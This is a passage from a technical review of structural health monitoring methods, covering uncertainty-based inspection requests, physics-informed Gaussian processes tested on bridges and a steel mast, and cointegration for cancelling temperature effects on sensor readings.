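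The classifier started with labelled data from one bridge, including every kind of damage, and a sample of healthy data from another. It used the healthy data to align the two bridges' natural frequencies. New readings then arrived one at a time. An inspection can reveal only the present condition of a bridge, so the method had to decide immediately whether to request one. It did so with a probability equal to its own uncertainty,

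$$\eta = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability it assigned to condition $c$ out of $C$. With four conditions, a reading that is 97 percent likely to be healthy and 1 percent likely to belong to each of three damage types has a 12 percent chance of triggering an inspection. If all four conditions are equally likely, an inspection is certain.

In the two transfers between the bridges that had been through frost, the method requested labels for 10.2 and 12.0 percent of readings. A classifier trained only on the new bridge requested 23.4 and 31.5 percent and was no more accurate. After inspections had labelled a few readings of minor damage, the method also aligned the bridges better and became better at recognising severe damage it had not yet seen on the new one. Michau and Fink had no such labels to correct a poor match between turbines.

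The method greatly reduces the number of inspections, but 10 to 12 percent would still mean two or three a day on a bridge measured every hour. Familiar, healthy conditions make up far more of a real bridge's life than of these short recordings, so the share would presumably be lower. However, the method does not limit the total number of inspections and could use up those available before serious damage appears.

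Inspections did not always correct a poor first alignment. For the third bridge, the classifier had only 14 healthy readings to align with at first. In some runs, borrowing data then gave worse results than learning from that bridge alone, even after several inspections. The approach also needs records of the relevant kinds of damage from a similar structure, which owners seldom have.

Costs are easier to justify where wear is routine and records are plentiful. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) applies a cost-based inspection rule to machining tools, which need regular replacement. Under the costs assumed in the study, five well-timed inspections led to a total cost 37 percent lower than periodic checks did. With less information about wear, the operator would replace some tools earlier than necessary.

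All these rules use the model's own probabilities to decide whether an inspection is needed, and those probabilities may be wrong outside the training range. Hughes and colleagues found that their bell-shaped model assigned outlying readings to a condition with too much confidence, and they warned that this could lead to missed inspections. They also used a boundary-based classifier, which compares each reading with labelled examples. It becomes uncertain when a reading is far from all of them, which makes an inspection more likely.

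## Does physical knowledge extend the range?

Physical knowledge can extend a monitor's range, but only for the behaviour that the knowledge describes. Readings from inside the training range do not determine how that behaviour continues beyond it, so the model must rely on an assumption. An engineer who knows how steel expands can often supply a better assumption than the default built into a neural network. A grey-box model combines physical knowledge with relations learned from data, whereas a black-box model learns everything from data and a white-box model consists of physical equations alone.

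Published comparisons can overstate how often physical knowledge helps. Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared several grey-box methods with purely learned models in *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, but state that they chose cases in which physics had already improved the predictions.

### Three ways to build physics into a Gaussian process

An engineer can replace the constant prior mean, to which a Gaussian process returns far from its data, with a physical formula $m(x)$. With a single noise-free training point $(x_1, y_1)$, the prediction becomes

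$$\mu(x) = m(x) + w\,\big(y_1 - m(x_1)\big),$$

where $w$ is again the similarity between $x$ and $x_1$. The prediction is the formula's value plus a learned correction that fades with distance. Suppose a formula for a pump's bearing temperature is 2 °C too low at 70 percent load, the edge of the data, and the length scale is 5 percentage points. The model adds 1.2 °C at 75 percent load but only 0.02 °C at 85 percent, where its prediction is no better than the formula.

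Cross, Gibson and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-informed machine learning for Structural Health Monitoring*, tried this on the Tamar Bridge. They predicted how far the deck moves lengthwise, using temperature and traffic as inputs. The record ran from September to January, and they trained the model on the first month. An ordinary Gaussian process did well around the training period but failed in the colder months. The researchers then added a prior mean in which the movement changes linearly with temperature, because the bridge's stay cables expand that way. They measured the result by the normalised mean squared error,

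$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{100}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ are the $N$ measured values, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measured values. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 100. The physical prior mean reduced the error from 68.65 to 7.33. In square roots, the typical error fell from 83 to 27 percent of the measurements' standard deviation. Physics supplied only the straight-line form. When Bradley and colleagues rebuilt the model, they fitted the line itself to early readings from the bridge.

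Physics can also go into the kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs. Pitchforth, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-informed change-point kernels for structural dynamics*, used one that does not fade with distance, again for the Tamar Bridge. Wind blowing across the deck produces a lift force that grows with the square of the wind speed $U$, so they chose

$$k(U,U') = \sigma_L^2\,(UU'+c)^2,$$

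with constants $\sigma_L$ and $c$ fitted to the data. If the prior mean is zero, a Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of the kernel's values between the new input and each training input. Every term in this sum is a quadratic function of $U$, so the prediction follows a quadratic curve at all wind speeds, including speeds that the bridge has never experienced.

Wind along the deck produces no such lift, so the researchers added a switch, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. It phases in the quadratic kernel for strong northerly and southerly winds, which cross the deck, and leaves other conditions to the usual bell-shaped kernel. They trained this model on 500 readings chosen at random from 2,500 and tested it on the rest. Its error in predicting the deck's vertical acceleration was 24.25, compared with 29.74 for a purely learned model.

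Random selection puts most test readings inside the training range, so this modest gain is weak evidence about extrapolation. Above the highest recorded wind speeds, the physical curve kept rising and the learned model fell back towards zero, but there were no readings to check either. The quadratic form is also questionable, because Worden and Cross had found that the same bridge's vibration grew in proportion to wind speed above 25 miles per hour. A straight line and a shallow quadratic curve can both fit the readings at recorded wind speeds but give very different predictions for a storm.

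A boundary condition requires less knowledge than a formula or a trend. A mast clamped to the ground cannot move at its base, whatever the weather. To build this in, an engineer writes the kernel as a sum of functions that are all zero at the base:

$$k(x,x') \approx \sum_{j} s_j\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x'), \qquad \phi_j(0)=0.$$

Here $x$ is the height above the base, the $\phi_j$ are sine waves that are zero at the base, and the $s_j$ are positive weights. Every prediction is a combination of these waves, so it is also zero at the base. Cross and colleagues built a similar condition into a model of a plate with holes. The model predicted the difference between the times that sound from a crack takes to reach two sensors. With training points only in the middle of the plate, the condition helped most towards the edges, and its advantage was clearest when there were few training points.

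### A steel mast in the cold

*Grey-box Gaussian processes for mode shape normalisation* (Möller, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these methods on a 9-metre outdoor steel lattice mast. The researchers used accelerometers at nine heights to find the mast's mode shapes. A mode shape describes how far each height swings, relative to the others, when the mast vibrates at one of its natural frequencies. In the first bending shape, the whole mast leans one way, and in the second, the upper and lower parts move in opposite directions. The researchers studied both shapes in two horizontal directions, x and y.

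Each model received a height and a temperature and predicted the size of the swing. The training data came from a week in February 2021 and included only temperatures above −5 °C, some of them below freezing. The test data went down to −9 °C, so the models had to extrapolate by no more than four degrees.

For the physical prior mean, the team calculated each shape with a finite-element model of the mast as 216 connected beams. For the boundary condition, they used sine waves that are zero at the base. They also tried a cruder version by adding artificial readings of zero at the base to the training data of an ordinary Gaussian process. None of this physical knowledge concerns temperature. The table gives the nMSE below −5 °C.

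| Mode shape | Purely learned | Artificial zeros at the base | Built-in boundary condition | Physical prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bending, y | 0.179 | 1.821 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| First bending, x | 1.802 | 4.060 | 0.140 | 0.041 |
| Second bending, y | 24.101 | 1.812 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| Second bending, x | 2.936 | 3.801 | 0.155 | 0.078 |

The prior mean cut the error by a factor of 200 on the second bending shape in the y direction, and by factors of 6 to 44 on the other three shapes. The built-in boundary condition cut the error by a factor of 172 on the second y-direction bending shape, and by factors of 2 to 19 on the others.

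The purely learned model is a weak baseline. Its prior mean is one average value for all heights, so the predicted shape flattens towards a constant as the temperature moves away from the training data. Much of the grey-box models' advantage may come from keeping the mast's usual shape. An engineer could do that without physics, by using the same average measured shape at every temperature, but Möller and colleagues did not test this option.

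A model can also have a small nMSE without capturing the effect of cold. Most of the variance in the test data presumably comes from differences between heights, because the top of the mast swings much further than the bottom. For the first bending shape in the x direction, the prior mean's error of 0.041 corresponds to 2 percent of the standard deviation, or very roughly 0.7 percent of the swing at the top. Cooling from above to below freezing changes that swing by 0.604 percent on average, and removing a strut changes it by only 0.097 percent. An engineer looking for a missing strut has to rely on the second bending shape in the y direction, which responds much more strongly to this damage but is also the shape on which the purely learned model did worst.

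Adding artificial zeros made the predictions worse than using no physics at all on three of the four shapes. Heights and temperatures together form a surface, and the base is a line across it. A limited number of artificial readings cannot keep the predictions at zero along the whole line. At −9 °C the model predicted a swing of 0.11 at the base, where the true value is zero.

The same artificial zeros did help in another test, where the researchers kept the temperatures familiar but left out the two lowest levels of sensors. The zeros reduced the error on all four shapes, for example from 12.5 to 1.3 on the first bending shape in the x direction. The finite-element prior mean reduced that error to 0.007. Knowledge about how the mast bends makes up for missing sensors along the mast better than it makes up for weather missing from the training data.

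The prior-mean model was also overconfident. For each prediction, a Gaussian process gives a standard deviation $s$, and Möller and colleagues scored the two together by averaging

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction and lower is better. If a prediction is off by 3 units, the score is 5.4 with $s=1$ and 2.5 with $s=3$, so a model pays for claiming more precision than it has. On both first bending shapes, the prior mean gave smaller errors than the built-in boundary condition but a worse score. In a monitor, a standard deviation that is too small places the alarm limits too close to the prediction, which causes false alarms.

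None of the models could have predicted the jump in the mode shapes near 0 °C without readings from around that temperature. Möller and colleagues attribute part of the jump to the soil, which stiffens when it freezes and thaws differently from how it froze. As a result, the mode shapes at some heights follow two branches, with different values at the same temperature. When the researchers thinned the training data to a few temperatures on either side of freezing, neither grey-box model reproduced both branches. A switching kernel like that of Pitchforth and colleagues might reproduce them, but Möller and colleagues expect it to need far more readings than they had.

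Möller and colleagues report that earlier work, some of it their own, also successfully used grey-box models to remove weather effects from natural frequencies. Karimi and Gundel, in *Enhancing Bridge Structural Health Monitoring*, did this for the natural frequency of a cable on a tied-arch bridge. Purely learned models already gave reasonable predictions, and adding physical knowledge improved them.

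### Locating a missing strut

In May 2021 the Hannover team removed one strut from the mast and tried to locate the damage from 725 recordings. Their method varies the stiffness of the finite-element model until the simulated change in the mode shapes matches the measured change. With $\varphi$ for a mode shape, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{shapes}}\big\lVert(\varphi^{\text{sim}}_{\text{damaged}}-\varphi^{\text{sim}}_{\text{healthy}})-(\varphi^{\text{meas}}_{\text{damaged}}-\varphi^{\text{ref}}_{\text{healthy}})\big\rVert^2.$$

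Once the mast is damaged, nobody can measure the last term, which is the shape the healthy mast would have at the current temperature. The researchers therefore either reused one earlier measurement or predicted the shape with a Gaussian process.

| Source of the healthy shape | Recordings with the damage correctly located |
|---|---|
| One measurement at 15.75 °C | 94.8% |
| One measurement at 5.26 °C | 66.2% |
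| One measurement at 19.53 °C | 8.7% |
| Purely learned, all healthy data | 87.7% |
| Physical prior mean, all healthy data | 90.8% |
| Purely learned, only data from 15 °C upwards | 43.7% |
| Physical prior mean, only data from 15 °C upwards | 68.6% |

Adding physics made little difference when the models were trained on all the healthy data. When the training data covered only warm periods, the purely learned model's performance fell by 44 percentage points and the grey-box model's by 22, so the physics-based prior mean halved the loss. The grey-box model still indicated the wrong location in almost a third of the recordings.

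A single measurement at 15.75 °C beat both models. It was close to 15.33 °C, the average temperature of the damaged period, but an operator could not have known that average in advance. Temperature also doesn't fully explain the results, because the measurement at 19.53 °C was closer to the average than the one at 5.26 °C but did far worse, perhaps because of measurement error or uneven heating by the sun.

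All 725 recordings came from the damaged mast, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. It also took place in spring, at temperatures well away from the jump near freezing.

### When the physics is wrong

Suppose an engineer uses the steady temperature rise from the pump example as the prior mean, but the cooling system reaches its capacity at 75 percent load. At 85 percent load, a healthy bearing reaches 87.5 °C, 15 °C above the prediction, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

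The opposite mistake can hide a fault. If the engineer builds in a capacity limit that the cooling system does not have, the model predicts 87.5 °C. A fault that heats the bearing by 15 °C produces exactly that reading. A healthy bearing would be cooler than predicted, which the monitor would flag only if it also checks for readings below the prediction. Tests on the old data would not reveal either mistake.

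The model's uncertainty estimate offers little protection, because far from the data it depends only on how far the engineer expects reality to depart from the formula. If the engineer sets the standard deviation of that departure at 3 °C, a 15 °C error is a five-standard-deviation event under the model.

Even established formulas can be too inaccurate for detecting small faults. Cross and colleagues used Morison's equation, a standard formula for wave forces on offshore structures, as a prior mean. The equation ignores effects such as the vortices that form behind a structure, and its errors are typically around 20 percent. It still improved predictions considerably when the training data covered few of the test conditions. But a monitor that relies on it where data are lacking would have difficulty detecting a fault that changes the force by 10 percent. The researchers recommend simple,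 well-founded physics and warn that a misspecified prior "could do more harm than good".

### Cancelling a shared trend

Engineers can sometimes remove the effect of the weather without predicting it or even measuring it. Cointegration, a method from econometrics, combines several drifting measurements so that their shared trend cancels. Suppose two sensors on a bridge record movements that depend on the temperature $T$, measured in degrees above some reference point. Sensor A moves 2 mm per degree and sensor B moves 3 mm per degree, so $a = 2T$ and $b = 3T$. Then

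$$r = 3a - 2b = 6T - 6T = 0$$

at every temperature. If the bridge has only ever been 10 to 30 degrees above the reference, and a heatwave takes it to 35, the sensors read 70 and 105 mm, both outside their old ranges, and $r$ is still zero. If damage then moves sensor A by another 4 mm and leaves B alone, $r$ rises to 12.

In practice nobody knows the factors 3 and 2 beforehand. Cross, Manson and colleagues (2012), in *Features for damage detection with insensitivity to environmental and operational variations*, estimated them from healthy data with the Johansen procedure. It fits a model of how the measurements change from one moment to the next,

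$$\Delta y_i = \Pi\, y_{i-1} + \sum_{j} B_j\,\Delta y_{i-j} + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ lists all the measurements at time $i$, $\Delta y_i$ is their latest change and $e_i$ is noise. The matrix $\Pi$ describes how the measurements return to their usual relation after a disturbance, and it contains the combinations that stay level. The $B_j$ describe short-term adjustments. The procedure ranks the combinations by how steady they are, and the researchers normally use the steadiest as the anomaly score.

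The researchers tested the method on a carbon-fibre plate. A disc on one edge sent vibrations through the plate every minute, and a sensor on the opposite edge recorded them at 50 frequencies. The plate stayed at 25 °C for most of a day. The temperature then cycled between 10 and 30 °C, and after about 41 hours the researchers drilled a 10 mm hole between the disc and the sensor. An ordinary novelty score trained at constant temperature raised alarms through most of the cycling. Apart from a brief spike when the cycling began, the cointegrated combination stayed within its limits until the drilling, then moved clearly outside them.

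The training data for this combination included almost two full temperature cycles, so the test included no new temperatures. The test shows that cointegration can separate damage from the effects of temperatures covered in training. The hole also lay directly in the path of the vibrations, and Cross and colleagues suggest trying less conspicuous damage.

The cancellation survives new conditions only if the measurements keep the same relation to each other. On the bridge, sensors A and B have to keep moving in the ratio 2 to 3. Neither has to respond linearly to temperature, because if $a = 2g(T)$ and $b = 3g(T)$, the combination is zero for any function $g$. On the Z24 bridge, cointegration would have cancelled the effect of frost if frost had changed all the natural frequencies in the same proportions as milder cold did. The cancellation fails if, for example, a joint near sensor B begins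 to stick at 30 degrees, so that B moves only 1 mm for each further degree. At 35 degrees, B then reads 95 mm instead of 105, and $r$ is 20, which is larger than the change the damage caused.

A new influence can break it too. If heavy traffic moves both sensors by the same amount $W$, then $r = 3W - 2W = W$, and every busy day looks like damage. Adding a third sensor that follows $c = T + 2W$ would solve this, because $5a - 3b - c$ cancels both temperature and traffic. Cross and colleagues expect cointegration to cope with several influences as long as there are more measurements than independent trends. But the procedure can find the right factors only if traffic varied in the training data, and with each additional trend it cancels, one more pattern of change can no longer cause an alarm.

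A fault that follows such a pattern goes unnoticed. Damage that moves sensor A by 2 mm and sensor B by 3 mm leaves $r$ at zero, just as one more degree of warmth would. Cross and colleagues point out that local damage usually affects sensors in different places differently, which gives some protection. A fault that softens the whole structure evenly is harder to distinguish from a warm day. A thermometer would help, because after the fault the two sensors would indicate 36 degrees above the reference while the thermometer showed 35.
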